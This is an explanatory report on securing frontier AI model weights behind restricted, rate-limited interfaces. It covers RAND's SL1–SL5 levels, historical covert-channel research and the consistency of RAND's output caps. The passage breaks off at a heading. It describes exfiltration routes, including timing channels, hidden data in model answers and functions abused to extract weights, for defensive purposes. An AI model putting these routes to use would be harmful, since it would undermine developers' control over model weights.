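# Restricted and rate-limited interfaces as the only access to frontier model weights

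## What does it mean to reach model weights only through an interface?

The weights of an AI model are the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, consists mostly of a very large file of these numbers and a comparatively short program that does arithmetic with them. Anyone with a copy of the file can run the model without its developer. Most users never get a copy and instead send text to the developer's servers, which do the arithmetic and return only the answer.

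Security researchers have proposed that almost everybody, including the developer's own staff, should reach model weights only through an interface. In such a design, every copy of the weights sits in a weight enclave, an isolated set of machines that also holds any software that must read the weights directly. People outside the enclave can make only certain kinds of request, and the design limits the total amount of data that can leave. This is meant to prevent exfiltration, the unauthorised copying of data (here, weights) out of the developer's control. Much of the current vocabulary comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a study of how to protect frontier models, the most capable models of their time, from theft. RAND, an American research organisation, interviewed about thirty security and AI experts for the study.

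### The file and its size

Engineers also call the weights parameters, and they usually give a model's size as a parameter count. The size of the file depends on that count and on how many bits each number takes up:

file size in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A model with one trillion parameters takes up 1 terabyte (TB) at 8 bits per parameter, 2 TB at 16 bits, and 0.5 TB at 4 bits. Rounding the weights to fewer bits reduces the model's quality, but often only slightly, which is one reason a thief may need to copy far less data than the stored file contains.

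The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 for anyone to download in July 2026. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gave its size as 2.8 trillion parameters and 1.56 TB. That is about 4.5 bits per parameter, so Moonshot must have rounded most of the weights to roughly 4 bits. At 16 bits per parameter, the file would have been 5.6 TB.

### Running and training a model

Inference means running a trained model on an input. The program first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words; by RAND's rule of thumb, three English words make about four tokens. It converts each token into a list of numbers, then combines these numbers with the model's weights in one layer after another. The intermediate results are called activations. This sequence of calculations, called a forward pass, produces a score, or logit, for every token in the model's vocabulary. The program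 turns the logits into probabilities, picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process for the next token.

How much information an outsider receives depends on where along this path the results leave the enclave. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, one chosen token carries at most 17 bits. The full set of logits behind that choice, at 16 bits each, takes up 200 kilobytes, nearly 100,000 times as much. The activations from all the layers can be larger still.

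Training creates the weights. A training program runs the model on a batch of text, measures how wrong its predictions were, and works backwards through the layers to compute gradients, which show how much a small change in each weight would change the error. The program then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error and moves on to the next batch. Occasionally it saves a checkpoint, a copy of the unfinished model together with the extra state needed to resume after a crash. Fine-tuning is a further, much shorter round of training that adapts a finished model to a task or changes its behaviour.

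Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that improvements in models increasingly come from work done after the main training run, such as refining models for particular tasks. So a developer can't simply lock the weights file away once it exists, because staff and their programs continue to read it and some of them modify it.

### Why a stolen copy matters

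Model weights cost far more to produce than to use. RAND cited training costs of a reported $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with less than half a cent for inference on a thousand tokens. Someone who steals the weights avoids paying for the training compute, collecting the training data and doing the research that training required. They still need computers to run the model and a description of its architecture, meaning how its layers are arranged. RAND thought the architecture was harder to keep secret than the weights, and noted that someone might infer it from the structure of the weights.

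A thief also escapes the developer's safeguards. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch the requests, block the dangerous ones and close a customer's account, but it can't do any of this for a copy on somebody else's machines. The thief can also fine-tune away the refusals that the developer trained into the model, as RAND's lead author, Sella Nevo, explained in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024). In March 2023 Meta's language model LLaMA, until then available only to approved researchers and government organisations, appeared on the web forum 4chan, and anyone could then download and alter it (Fortune, 2023).

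Nobody can recall a stolen copy of the weights. The report *Beyond the Binary* (2026) makes this point about weights that developers publish deliberately, and it applies equally to stolen ones. Once weights are out, they can quickly become a running service. When Willison wrote about the release of Kimi K3, seven providers were already selling access to it. Moonshot's licence requires large hosting businesses to sign an agreement with the company first, but that won't stop people who don't care about being sued.

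Nevo partly accepted the objection that a stolen model soon becomes outdated because a better one will appear within months. In a race between countries for economic advantage, a stolen model loses value over time, although it could still put the thief years ahead of where they would have been. But a model that can help someone do something terrible can still do so after its developer has released a successor.

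The case for an enclave applies to model weights, but not to everything an AI company wants to keep secret. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, point out that a company can isolate its weights as a separate digital object, while a valuable training technique is spread across code, documents and people's memories, and someone can reveal it in a short conversation. Guarding a model's weights also achieves nothing once the developer has published them.

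### Holding the file and using it

Anyone with general read access to the weight file can normally copy it. Nevo said in August 2024 that hundreds of people had access to the weights even at the companies that took security most seriously, and he illustrated the risk with a rough calculation. Suppose a chief executive has 50 employees and is 98% sure that each one would never leak the weights. If the employees decide independently, the chance that none of them leaks is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36%, so the chance of a leak is almost two-thirds. Nevo called the estimate simplistic, and the independence assumption is crude, but it is hard to dispute that the risk grows with the number of people who have access. An outsider who takes over an employee's account also gets that employee's access.

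Reducing the number of people with access to model weights is difficult because they use the weights to develop models, maintain the infrastructure, or study what goes on inside a model. An interface can avoid this conflict by letting people use the weights without possessing them. Nevo compared this to the general public's access, saying that in some sense "we all have access to the weights" through a very limited interface that only does inference.

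Organisations that handle cryptographic keys have long worked this way, using hardware security modules (HSMs). *Hardware Security Module (HSM)*, a glossary entry from NIST, the US standards institute, describes a physical device that protects and manages keys and does the cryptographic processing. Because the processing happens inside the device, the key never has to leave it. TechTarget's *What is a hardware security module* gives the example of signing a digital certificate, an electronic document used to verify someone's identity. An authorised user sends the certificate to the module, which signs it with the private key it holds and returns it without the user or the user's software ever seeing the key.

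An attacker who breaks into the user's computer can still get things signed, but only while the connection lasts, whereas one who steals the key could forge signatures anywhere. Similarly, someone who hijacks an account on an AI service can use the model only while they have access to the account, but someone who has the weights can run it without the service. RAND called for the development of HSM-like devices built for machine learning.

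The analogy is limited because cryptographers design signature schemes so that even a large collection of signatures reveals practically nothing about the key, while nobody designs neural networks with that goal. Nevo guessed that neural networks hide their weights less well than purpose-built cryptographic functions hide their inputs. The experts RAND consulted disagreed about how hard it is to reconstruct a model from its answers, with views ranging from trivial to mathematically impossible.

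Model weights are hard to steal through a slow channel because they are so large. At 100 bits per second, a typical modern cryptographic key of 256 bits would leak in under three seconds, while one terabyte of weights would take about 2,500 years. Even if a thief needed only a small fraction of the file, a limit on outgoing data that would be useless for protecting a key can be very useful for protecting a model. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, gives this reasoning for its own limits on egress, the flow of data out of the environments that hold its weights.

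### Two kinds of limit

These designs use two different limits. A restricted interface limits the kinds of requests someone can make. For example, it might only accept and return text, with no command for opening a file. An output cap limits how much data of any kind can come out in a given time.

Request limits on AI services count one customer's queries, whereas an output cap limits the total data leaving the enclave. The cap counts every bit, whether or not it looks like part of the weights. Nevo insisted on this because a program can transform the weights before sending them out, and a filter designed to recognise weights could then miss them.

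Either limit can fail without the other, as an example from RAND shows. Imagine a function that returns the single weight at a given position in the weight file. An engineer might have a good reason to use it when tracking down a bug, and a reviewer might approve it because each call reveals only one weight out of a trillion. But a short script could request every position in turn and copy the whole model. At a million calls per second, this would take less than twelve days. With an output cap of 100 bits per second, the script would collect about twelve weights each second, and the theft would again take some 2,500 years.

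Now suppose the company relies on the cap alone. To leave room for answers to paying customers, it sets the cap at 10 gigabytes per day (an invented figure). The same one-weight function can now deliver the full terabyte in about 100 days without exceeding the cap, if the thief manages to use most of the allowance. If the company removes the function, so that the enclave returns only the model's written answers, 10 gigabytes per day is much less useful to the thief. The thief would have to work backwards from the answers to the weights, or tamper with the software inside the enclave so that the answers carry hidden data.

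The two limits therefore trade off against each other. The more freedom people have in what they run on the weights, the lower the cap on outgoing data has to be.

### Who the limits are meant to stop

How strict the interface must be depends on the attacker. RAND sorted attackers into five classes by the people, time and money behind a single operation, and defined a security level (SL) to match each class. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted both scales unchanged in 2026.

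| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough scale of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try everyone at random | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or one employee with fewer resources and real access |
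| SL4 | Leading state services in their standard operations | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources such as legal cover and intercepted communications |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists with methods years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion |

The budget grows tenfold from SL1 to SL2 and from SL3 to SL4, but a hundredfold from SL2 to SL3 and from SL4 to SL5. RAND drew up the classes in consultation with experts and presents them as rough thresholds along a continuum.

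SL3 is the first level that covers insiders. They are the main reason to restrict interfaces, since defenses against outsiders do little to stop an employee. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 SL4-size operations per year, so a company with a leading model has to consider that it may be the target of one. SL5 covers the handful of operations that such a state cares about most, and RAND's claim about defense is weaker there. A system at the lower levels can "likely" thwart its attackers, whereas at SL5 someone could "plausibly" claim that it thwarts most of them. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 not yet achievable.

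RAND's scale assumes a foreign state that steals in secret. A company whose own government is willing to use its powers against it at home faces a harder problem at every level. Other researchers still use RAND's levels. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) takes the top level as the target for a data-centre standard. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues now call the levels for weights WSL1 to WSL5, to distinguish them from a parallel scale they have added for research secrets.

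## What did computer security already know about stopping a program from leaking a secret?

The software inside a weight enclave has to read the weights to do its job, and an attacker may have tampered with that software. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes the same difficulty on the shared computers of the 1970s. In the paper, a customer gives private data to a program written by someone else, called a service. Ordinary access controls can stop the service from reading the customer's other files, but it has to read the data it works on, and it might pass that data to its owner. Unlike bad results, a leak generally leaves the customer no evidence to complain about. Lampson called preventing such leaks the confinement problem. An AI company with an enclave is in the customer's position, with the weights as the private data.

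### Three kinds of channel

Lampson sorted the possible leaks into storage, legitimate and covert channels.

A storage channel is anything that the service can write and an outside program can read. The simplest example is a file in the owner's directory. A less obvious one works even if the service can only read files. Many systems don't let one program write to a file while another is reading it. The service can hold a file open to mean 1 or leave it closed to mean 0, and the owner's program finds out which by trying to open it for writing. With two more files to signal "bit ready" and "bit received", the programs can pass a stream of any length.

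A legitimate channel carries information that is supposed to get out. Lampson's example was the bill. The service's owner must receive a copy, and the service could hide data in the amount. A standard form for bills could reduce this leak to a few bits or tens of bits. Lampson proposed eliminating it by having the customer calculate the bill in advance from published prices, with the service free to refuse the job.

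Lampson used "covert channel" to mean a channel that was not intended to carry information at all. For example, a service can alternate between heavy calculation and heavy disk use, and another program on the same machine can detect the changes in speed. Such a signal is noisy and may be very slow, but information theory provides codes that can send a message reliably over any nonzero signal, however faint. Later writers also counted storage channels as covert, and divided covert channels into storage and timing channels.

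Total isolation would solve the confinement problem, but Lampson called it impractical because even routine requests to the operating system can leak information. The operating system could instead disguise the program's behaviour by slowing it down or adding pointless disk accesses. Lampson expected this to take a lot of resources, and mentioned limiting the capacity of the covert channels as a less demanding alternative for customers who can accept some leakage. An output cap applies the same idea to everything that leaves an enclave.

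### How timing carries bits

Much of the later work was for military computers that held data at several levels of classification. On such a machine, information may flow from a less secret side, called Low, to a more secret side, called High, but not back. Kang and Moskowitz (1993), in *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication*, studied what happens when Low sends High a series of messages and High acknowledges each one. The timing of the acknowledgements can leak secrets even though their content is always the same. An attacker can exploit this by planting a Trojan horse, a program that secretly works for the attacker, on each side. The one in High sends each acknowledgement after a delay of either *t* or 2*t*, and the one in Low reads the short delay as 0 and the long delay as 1.

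The capacity of this channel is the highest average rate at which it can carry bits, using the best possible code. To find it, let N(k) be the number of different messages that take exactly k units of time, where one unit is *t*. Every message begins with either a short delay, which leaves k − 1 units for the rest, or a long one, which leaves k − 2. So:

N(k) = N(k − 1) + N(k − 2)

This gives the Fibonacci numbers 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on. In ten units of time there are 89 possible messages, and picking one of 89 conveys log₂ 89, or about 6.5 bits. That is 0.65 bits per unit. For longer messages the figure approaches its limit:

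capacity = log₂((1 + √5) ÷ 2) ≈ 0.69 bits per unit of time

If *t* is 10 milliseconds, the capacity is about 69 bits per second. Sending plain zeros and ones in equal numbers achieves 67, so the clever code gains very little. Adding more possible delays (3*t*, 4*t* and so on) raises the capacity towards 100 bits per second.

Engineers did this kind of calculation for real systems. The National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (1993), written for companies that sold computers to the US government, includes two examples from the Secure Xenix operating system running on an IBM desktop. In the first, one program sends bits by filling or freeing a table the system uses to track files, and another reads them by checking whether it can open a file. Each bit takes 18 to 30 milliseconds, and the capacity is 47.63 bits per second. The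 second channel depends on whether a directory is empty, and some of its bits take three seconds. The guide lists its capacity as 0.512 bits per second, but the equation printed beside that figure gives about 0.74.

These figures are for the attacker's best case, in which no other programs are running. Activity from other programs can cut the rate by up to about 75%, but the Center advised engineers not to rely on that.

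### How much leakage the US military accepted

In 1985 the US Department of Defense adopted the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria as its standard for judging the security of computers. One section, *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, set out how fast a leak could be:

| Capacity of a covert channel | The Department's position |
|---|---|
| Above 100 bits per second | "High"; such a channel should not exist in a computer that holds classified data |
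| Below 1 bit per second | Acceptable in most settings |
| Above 0.1 bits per second | The system should be able to record use of the channel, wherever possible |

The Department chose 100 bits per second because many computer terminals ran at about that speed. It seemed wrong to call a computer secure if secrets could leave it as fast as ordinary output did.

It didn't require a leak rate of zero because the usual ways of slowing a covert channel also slow the computer for its legitimate users. Some slow channels were also built so deeply into the design of these systems that removing them could be very expensive. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, argued that nobody could ever completely remove covert channels from many practical high-security systems. A reliable database, for example, has to confirm that it has stored an update, and the confirmation can carry a signal. Still,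 the accepted rate of one bit per second adds up to about 11 kilobytes per day, which is several pages of text.

The Center's 1993 guide described three responses to a known channel: remove it, slow it down with noise or delays, or record its use to deter people. The records can't show what was leaked if the thief encrypted the data first. Nevo argues for capping all outgoing data, whether or not they look like weights, for the same reason.

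The Center also admitted that the limits of 0.1 and 1 bit per second were "not justified based on any specific policy", and argued that the right limit depends on the secret. In its first example, a computer processes up to 10,000 classified satellite images of about 2 million bits each. A channel of 10,000 bits per second would leak about 18 images per hour, less than 0.2% of the collection. The Center considered this threat negligible, partly because an audit would probably catch anyone who used the channel for so long. In the second example, a computer generates 64-bit encryption keys that are valid for eight hours. A channel of 0.1 bits per second would leak a key in under 11 minutes, so the Center suggested a limit of 0.002 bits per second, which is five million times lower than the rate in the first example.

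The satellite example is the closest precedent for the argument about weights, but it isn't very convincing for the photographs themselves. Eighteen secret photographs per hour could do a lot of harm because each is useful by itself, whereas a random 0.2% of a weight file is much less useful.

Two other features of the guidance are poorly suited to protecting model weights. The Department's limits applied to each channel separately, although several channels used in parallel can leak faster than any one of them. The Center also left out channels that only administrators could exploit, reasoning that administrators had to be trusted anyway and had easier ways to leak. But insiders with privileged access are a large part of the threat to an AI company.

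### Blurred clocks

A program needs an accurate clock to receive a timing signal, so one solution is to make every clock on the machine inaccurate. Wei-Ming Hu of Digital Equipment Corporation first described this technique, called fuzzy time, in 1991. The company built it into the VAX security kernel, which ran several virtual machines on one VAX computer and isolated them from each other.

Fuzzy time was a response to fast channels in the hardware. When two processors share a bus, the set of wires leading to memory, a program on one can signal by crowding the bus or leaving it free, and a program on the other can detect the signal by timing its own memory accesses. Gray (1993), in *On analyzing the bus-contention channel under fuzzy time*, put this channel's speed at more than 1,000 bits per second. Under fuzzy time, the VAX kernel gave programs a clock that ticked at random intervals averaging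 20 milliseconds. It also held back arriving data and other events until the next tick, so that programs couldn't use them as a better clock.

This reduced the system's performance by only 5–6%, according to the National Computer Security Center. But Trostle (1993), in *Modelling a Fuzzy Time System*, analysed a model of such a machine and predicted that a channel of roughly 50 bits per second would remain, fifty times the rate that the Department of Defense found acceptable. Trostle suggested closing or reducing the channel by redesigning the scheduler, the part of the system that decides which program runs next. Vattikonda, Das and Shacham (2011), in *Eliminating Fine Grained Timers in Xen*, returned to the idea of fuzzy time for cloud computing, where different customers' virtual machines share a processor.

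### The one-way Pump

The US Naval Research Laboratory worked on the acknowledgement problem. A link that physically carries data in only one direction, now usually called a data diode, would remove the timing channel, but then Low would never know whether a message had arrived. Kang and Moskowitz proposed a device called the Pump, which sits between the two sides and works as follows:

1. Low sends a message to the Pump, which stores it in a buffer.
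2. The Pump acknowledges the message itself, after a random delay. The average delay depends on how quickly High has been accepting messages recently.
3. The Pump passes the message to High, and deletes it once High confirms receipt.

High can send Low a clear signal only when the buffer is full, because Low then has to wait for High to make room. To fill the buffer, High must accept messages slowly. But this raises the average delay, which makes Low's later acknowledgements slower and noisier. The random delay has no fixed maximum, because if it did, High could wait slightly longer than the maximum and send a signal with no noise.

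Kang and Moskowitz concluded that the Pump cuts the worst-case capacity for leaks to less than 1/n of an ordinary protocol's, where n is the number of messages the buffer can hold. If an ordinary link could leak 1,000 bits per second, a Pump with room for 100 messages would reduce this to below 10. They derived this bound from three strategies an attacker might use, but relied partly on judgement for the third because a full analysis was too complicated.

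The Pump has almost no effect on performance when there are no Trojan horses, since High and Low then run at about the same average speed. Other designs gave up some speed for a firmer guarantee. *Experimental Results of Covert Channel Limitation in One Way Communication Systems* (Ogurtsov, Orman and colleagues, 1997) presented a "Quantized Pump" with a provable limit on the leak. One version ran at 90% of the speed of a comparison protocol, and a simpler version with a smaller buffer ran at 45%.

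The Pump's main drawback is its limited use. Kang, Moore and Moskowitz acknowledged in *Design and Assurance Strategy for the NRL Pump* (1997) that only programs that need very little information back from High can use it. They favoured small special-purpose devices because general-purpose computers with this level of security had largely failed. Manufacturers had built only a handful in twenty years, and few organisations used them in daily operations because they were expensive, awkward and behind the commercial market. The Laboratory finished a hardware version of the Pump in January 2004. Kang, Moskowitz and Chincheck reported in *The Pump* that about 60 were in use, at $3,000 each for military customers.

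### Small secrets and large ones

These researchers mostly worried about secrets that were short or useful in small pieces. The gap between a cryptographic key and a file of weights is equally wide at all the leak rates they dealt with:

| Leak rate (bits per second) | Where the rate comes from | Time to leak a 256-bit key | Time to leak 1 TB of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Department of Defense threshold for recording use | 43 minutes | 2.5 million years |
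| 1 | Department of Defense limit for acceptable channels | 4 minutes | 250,000 years |
| 50 | Trostle's estimate for fuzzy time | 5 seconds | 5,000 years |
| 100 | Start of the Department's "high" range | 3 seconds | 2,500 years |
| 1,000 | Bus channel without fuzzy time | 0.3 seconds | 250 years |

A thief who needs only 1% of the file would still take two and a half years to extract that much, even at 1,000 bits per second.

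Capacity is a more reliable measure for large secrets than for small ones. Moskowitz and Kang gave the example of a channel whose first bit takes one unit of time and whose every later bit takes twice as long as the one before. Its capacity is therefore zero, but it still delivers a four-bit message perfectly in 15 units. For short secrets, they wanted a second test that accounted for the message's length, the time it takes to send and how accurately it arrives. They thought capacity was fine for very long files sent over a long period, and a weight file fits that description.

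This work relies on the assumption that little needs to come out, which doesn't hold for an AI service. The Pump lets large amounts of data into the secret side and returns only acknowledgements. An AI service has to send its answers out of the enclave, and these are a legitimate channel in Lampson's sense. One user receiving 50 tokens per second, at up to 17 bits per token, gets up to 850 bits per second, and a large service has many thousands of users at once. If someone has tampered with the software in the enclave, far more data could leak out hidden in those answers than through the timing channels the military researchers studied. Lampson's remedy is also harder to apply, because a customer can work out a bill from a price list, but the only general way to work out what a model should have answered is to run the model again.

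## What did RAND's 2024 security levels propose?

AI companies already kept outsiders away from their weights before RAND finished its study. In October 2023 OpenAI said it gave third parties access to its most capable models through an API, a programming interface, so that the weights "remain controlled". VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, which covered an interim version of RAND's study, quoted this statement. The final version recommended that a company's own researchers and engineers lose direct access to the weights too.

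VentureBeat reported that the interim version counted 40 ways to steal weights. The final version lists 38. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that the final version recommends 167 security measures, only a few of which concern interfaces and output caps. RAND described these measures as a rough minimum for each level and left security teams free to adapt them.

The levels are cumulative, so a company at SL3 must also meet the requirements of SL1 and SL2. At SL2, researchers may still copy the weights to a separate server for their own work, and the whole development team may have access. Restricted interfaces begin at SL3, where a company keeps the weights in a few centrally managed places and employees can't make extra copies on their own. Even authorised users can't read the file directly. Every way of accessing a copy must meet at least one approved constraint, and RAND suggested three alternatives,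 called A, B and C.

### Alternative A: reviewed functions

Under alternative A, people can use only functions that the security team has reviewed and certified as hard to abuse for extracting the full weights. The function for ordinary use takes text and returns either the chosen tokens or the logits. Nevo suggested that staff might get perhaps 50 other reviewed functions for their work.

For fine-tuning, RAND suggested two functions, available only to trusted researchers. One runs the model forwards. It accepts embedding vectors, which are the lists of numbers that stand for tokens, and returns the results of the model's final layer. The other works backwards, accepting gradients for the final layer and returning gradients for the inputs. If *x* is the input, *h* is the final layer's result and *L* is the error the researcher wants to reduce, the functions do this:

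forward: *x* → *h*

backward: ∂L/∂h → ∂L/∂x

Between the two calls, the researcher calculates *L* and ∂L/∂h on their own computer. They can repeat this cycle to find inputs that reduce the error, or to train a small extra network placed before or after the model. Neither function changes the weights, so a company that wanted to fine-tune the whole model would need another function inside the enclave to update them.

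Calculating the error outside the enclave also avoids a weakness that RAND warned about. RAND said that if the enclave let an engineer supply any formula for the error (a loss function) and returned its value, the engineer could easily extract the weights. The simplest way would presumably be to write a "loss function" that ignores the model's predictions and returns the value of one weight. The two fine-tuning functions don't have this flaw, but they release large arrays of numbers calculated from the weights, and someone might be able to work out the weights from those.

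At SL3, Alternative A limits how many inferences per second someone can run with one set of login credentials, but it does not cap output. RAND estimated that even at 100 tokens per second, a thief would probably need months to extract all the weights. The basis for this estimate is unclear. At that rate, 1 TB of output would take about 150 years if the function returns only tokens, at up to 17 bits each, but 14 hours if it returns the full logits for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. A thief who had to infer the weights from honest answers would be slower in both cases, but allowing "tokens or logits" still leaves a very large range of possible extraction times.

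### Alternative B: any code, but little output

A fixed list of functions is inconvenient for research, and some of the employees RAND interviewed complained about it. Alternative B lets authorised users run any code on the weights, in a secure environment that limits total output. RAND suggested a limit of less than 1% of the size of the weights per year.

In RAND's example, a server has one connection for bringing in code and data and another for sending out results at no more than 400 KB per hour. Each approved researcher could also get a quota of 1 GB per month to use however they wished. The company would set a hard limit on the number of accounts with quotas, perhaps 50.

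Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that humans can't meaningfully process more than about 100 bits per second, so a researcher shouldn't need much data to understand a result. But the software has to send that data efficiently. Nevo's example was a graph of some statistic about the weights. A picture of the graph takes up a lot of data, but the server could send only the numbers, and the researcher's computer could draw the graph. At 400 KB per hour, a 400 KB picture would take an hour to arrive, while a thousand 32-bit numbers would take 36 seconds.

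Companies would have to build tools for this, and RAND added that the tools should also keep users from accidentally using up their quota. The argument about reading speed applies only to output that a person will read. If the output is meant for another program, that program also has to run inside the secure environment.

RAND told companies to base the cap on the effective size of the weights. It advised them to assume that a thief would take only 4 bits of each weight, even if the stored file uses more. Many frontier models also use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only some parts of the model, so a thief might get dangerous capabilities from perhaps 25% of the weights. Since people will probably find further shortcuts, RAND advised assuming an effective size at least ten times smaller than the model's size in memory, and preferably smaller still.

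RAND was unsure whether 1% of a model's weights would be of any use to a thief. But it warned that this could change, and that output caps might become impractical if much smaller models became dangerous.

### Alternative C: a closed room

Alternative C puts the weights on a computer or network with no outside connections, in a room that no electronic device may enter or leave. Engineers inside can run any code and see unlimited output. Nevo meant it for the rare work that needs to read large parts of the weights freely. That might include some research into how models work internally, although people dispute whether that research needs such access.

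The room is secure only if people can't carry much data out in their heads or on paper. This seems a safe assumption for a whole model, since a page printed with 5,000 hexadecimal digits holds 2.5 KB and 1 TB would fill 400 million pages. RAND was more worried that it could become harder to make sure nobody is carrying a hidden device. A closed room is also more expensive than the alternatives and harder to provide for many people.

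RAND acknowledged that many existing ways of working, including popular software for debugging and interpretability research, don't fit any of the three alternatives.

### How many people get access

RAND also set limits at SL3 on how many people can use each route:

| Type of access | Maximum number of people |
|---|---|
| Running any code behind an output cap (alternative B) | 100 |
| Working directly with the weights on an isolated network (alternative C) | 50 |
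| Making copies of the weights | 20 |

Outside companies get no access to the weights, and employees have to renew their permissions periodically.

By Nevo's rough calculation, even if a company is 98% sure of each of 20 people, there is about a one-in-three chance that at least one of them would leak the weights. So RAND didn't want any of them to be able to make a copy alone. Someone who needs a copy, for a new data centre for example, has to get approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the head of security. The approval covers only a fixed number of copies. At least two people also have to approve any change to sensitive code, including the code that controls the interfaces.

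### SL4: limits built into hardware

At SL4, where the attackers are state services, RAND no longer trusts software or general-purpose computers to enforce the most important limits. A company at this level keeps its weights only in "protected setups", which are physically separate from its other systems and can range from one server to a data centre.

Hardware limits the speed of every continuous connection leaving the setup, for example with cables that can carry data only slowly. Together, the connections must not release more data per year than a certain share of the weights' size. RAND suggested 5% but said that setting the figure accurately would need more research.

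The 5% cap at SL4 covers much more than the 1% cap at SL3 because it includes answers to customers. The SL3 cap applies only to alternative B, so those answers don't count towards it. For a 1 TB model, 5% per year is 50 GB, or about 12,700 bits per second. RAND's wording leaves open whether a company with several protected setups gets 5% for each or 5% altogether. With 5% each, twenty setups could release as much data in a year as the whole model file contains.

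All traffic also has to pass through simple, specialised hardware that can't run arbitrary code. RAND suggested field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), which are chips with configurable circuits, or application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), which are chips built for one task. This hardware would accept requests for inference and, if necessary, for training or fine-tuning. Read strictly, this rules out alternative B for outside users, because they could no longer send in their own code.

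Other SL4 measures protect the interface from tampering. At least 24 hours must pass between someone proposing a change to the interface's code and the company approving it. Otherwise, an attacker who had taken over several employees' computers could propose a change and approve it overnight. The company also tests the isolation by having software inside the protected setup continually try to contact the internet, and by having a team search for other ways out. RAND suspected that cloud providers' standard services couldn't meet SL4's requirements for storing weights.

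### SL5: an isolated network or a sealed device

SL5 allows two ways of storing the weights. The first is a completely isolated network, where RAND expected companies to do their training and at least part of their research. Data would rarely leave it, and only after several people had reviewed and approved the transfer. The data would be encrypted and carried on a medium such as an optical disc that could hold at most 1% of the weights. No more than 50 GB could leave per month across all forms of communication.

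The second option is a device like an HSM, built for machine learning. It would hold the weights themselves and do only inference and a limited kind of fine-tuning. Its hardware would restrict the loss function and other settings so that nobody could extract the weights within the number of requests expected over the device's lifetime. RAND expected companies to use these devices for all their production services, including those for customers. A company would load a newly trained model into the devices inside the isolated network, and they would be the only storage devices that could carry the weights out.

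RAND considered such devices far more robust than anything else it proposed, because no person or group could use the weights except through a few fixed operations. It took the idea from how root certificate authorities, which vouch for websites' identities, protect their private keys. But RAND didn't know of anyone who had built a version for AI models. It left open how the devices would share weights during training, whether they could copy weights to each other when demand rose, and how to stop people from extracting the weights through gradients and answers.

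The specification also had smaller problems. RAND wanted the device's casing to meet "Security Level 6" of FIPS 140-3, a US standard for cryptographic equipment, but that standard has only four levels.

### Do the numbers fit together?

RAND gave some limits as fixed amounts of data and others as a share of the file. This table converts them for a 1 TB model. The last column uses an effective size of 100 GB because RAND advises assuming at least a tenfold reduction in size.

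| Limit | Bits per second | Share of 1 TB released per year | Time to release 100 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL3: one server at 400 KB per hour | 890 | 0.35% | 29 years |
| SL3: 1% of the weights per year | 2,500 | 1% | 10 years |
| SL3: one researcher's quota of 1 GB per month | 3,000 | 1.2% | 8 years |
| SL4: 5% of the weights per year | 12,700 | 5% | 2 years |
| SL3: fifty quotas of 1 GB per month | 152,000 | 60% | 2 months |
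| SL5: 50 GB per month | 152,000 | 60% | 2 months |

The limit of 400 KB per hour is about 890 bits per second. The figure of 100 bits per second that appears right after it is how fast a researcher can read, not a conversion of the limit. The server can therefore send nearly nine times as much as its user can read, and it can continue overnight.

The server limit doesn't match the quota either. At 400 KB per hour, one server can send only about 290 MB in a month, so a researcher would need more than three servers running constantly to use up the 1 GB quota.

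The researchers' combined quota is a bigger problem. Fifty quotas of 1 GB per month add up to 600 GB per year, which is 60% of a 1 TB file and sixty times the suggested cap of 1%. They would stay within the cap only if the weights took up at least 60 TB, nearly forty times the size of Kimi K3. RAND suggested only 50 accounts, but its access rules also allow 100 people to use this route. With full quotas, those 100 people could take out more than 1 TB in a year.

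RAND argued that even if several researchers used their full quotas to steal weights nonstop, the theft would take long enough to be less feasible or less useful. This is convincing for a single researcher, who would need eight years to take out 100 GB, but much less so for all fifty accounts, which would need two months. An outsider might take over the accounts or the system that manages the quotas, so the faster theft wouldn't require fifty dishonest employees. However, the cap isn't meant to be the only protection. SL3 also includes monitoring and requires two independent layers of security, each of which should hold if the other fails completely.

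The quotas could be much smaller if they were really based on reading speed. Someone who reads at 100 bits per second for 160 hours a month takes in 7.2 MB. Fifty such people would need 4.3 GB per year, or about 0.4% of a 1 TB file. So a 1% cap could work for fifty researchers who only need to read their results, as long as their monthly quotas were closer to 10 MB than 1 GB.

The SL5 limit of 50 GB per month equals the fifty quotas combined. It is twelve times SL4's 5% cap for a 1 TB model, and the two limits match only for a 12 TB model. The SL4 cap applies to continuous connections, while at SL5 data leave the isolated network only in transfers that several people have approved. That review could justify a higher limit, but reviewers, like filters, can miss disguised weights.

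RAND presented most of these numbers as examples, and it makes sense to treat them that way. A company could follow the general method by estimating the effective size, deciding how long a theft should take, and calculating the cap from those two figures. But if it copied all of RAND's SL3 figures for a 1 TB model, researchers using their full quotas would exceed the annual cap within a week.

### What the experts disagreed about

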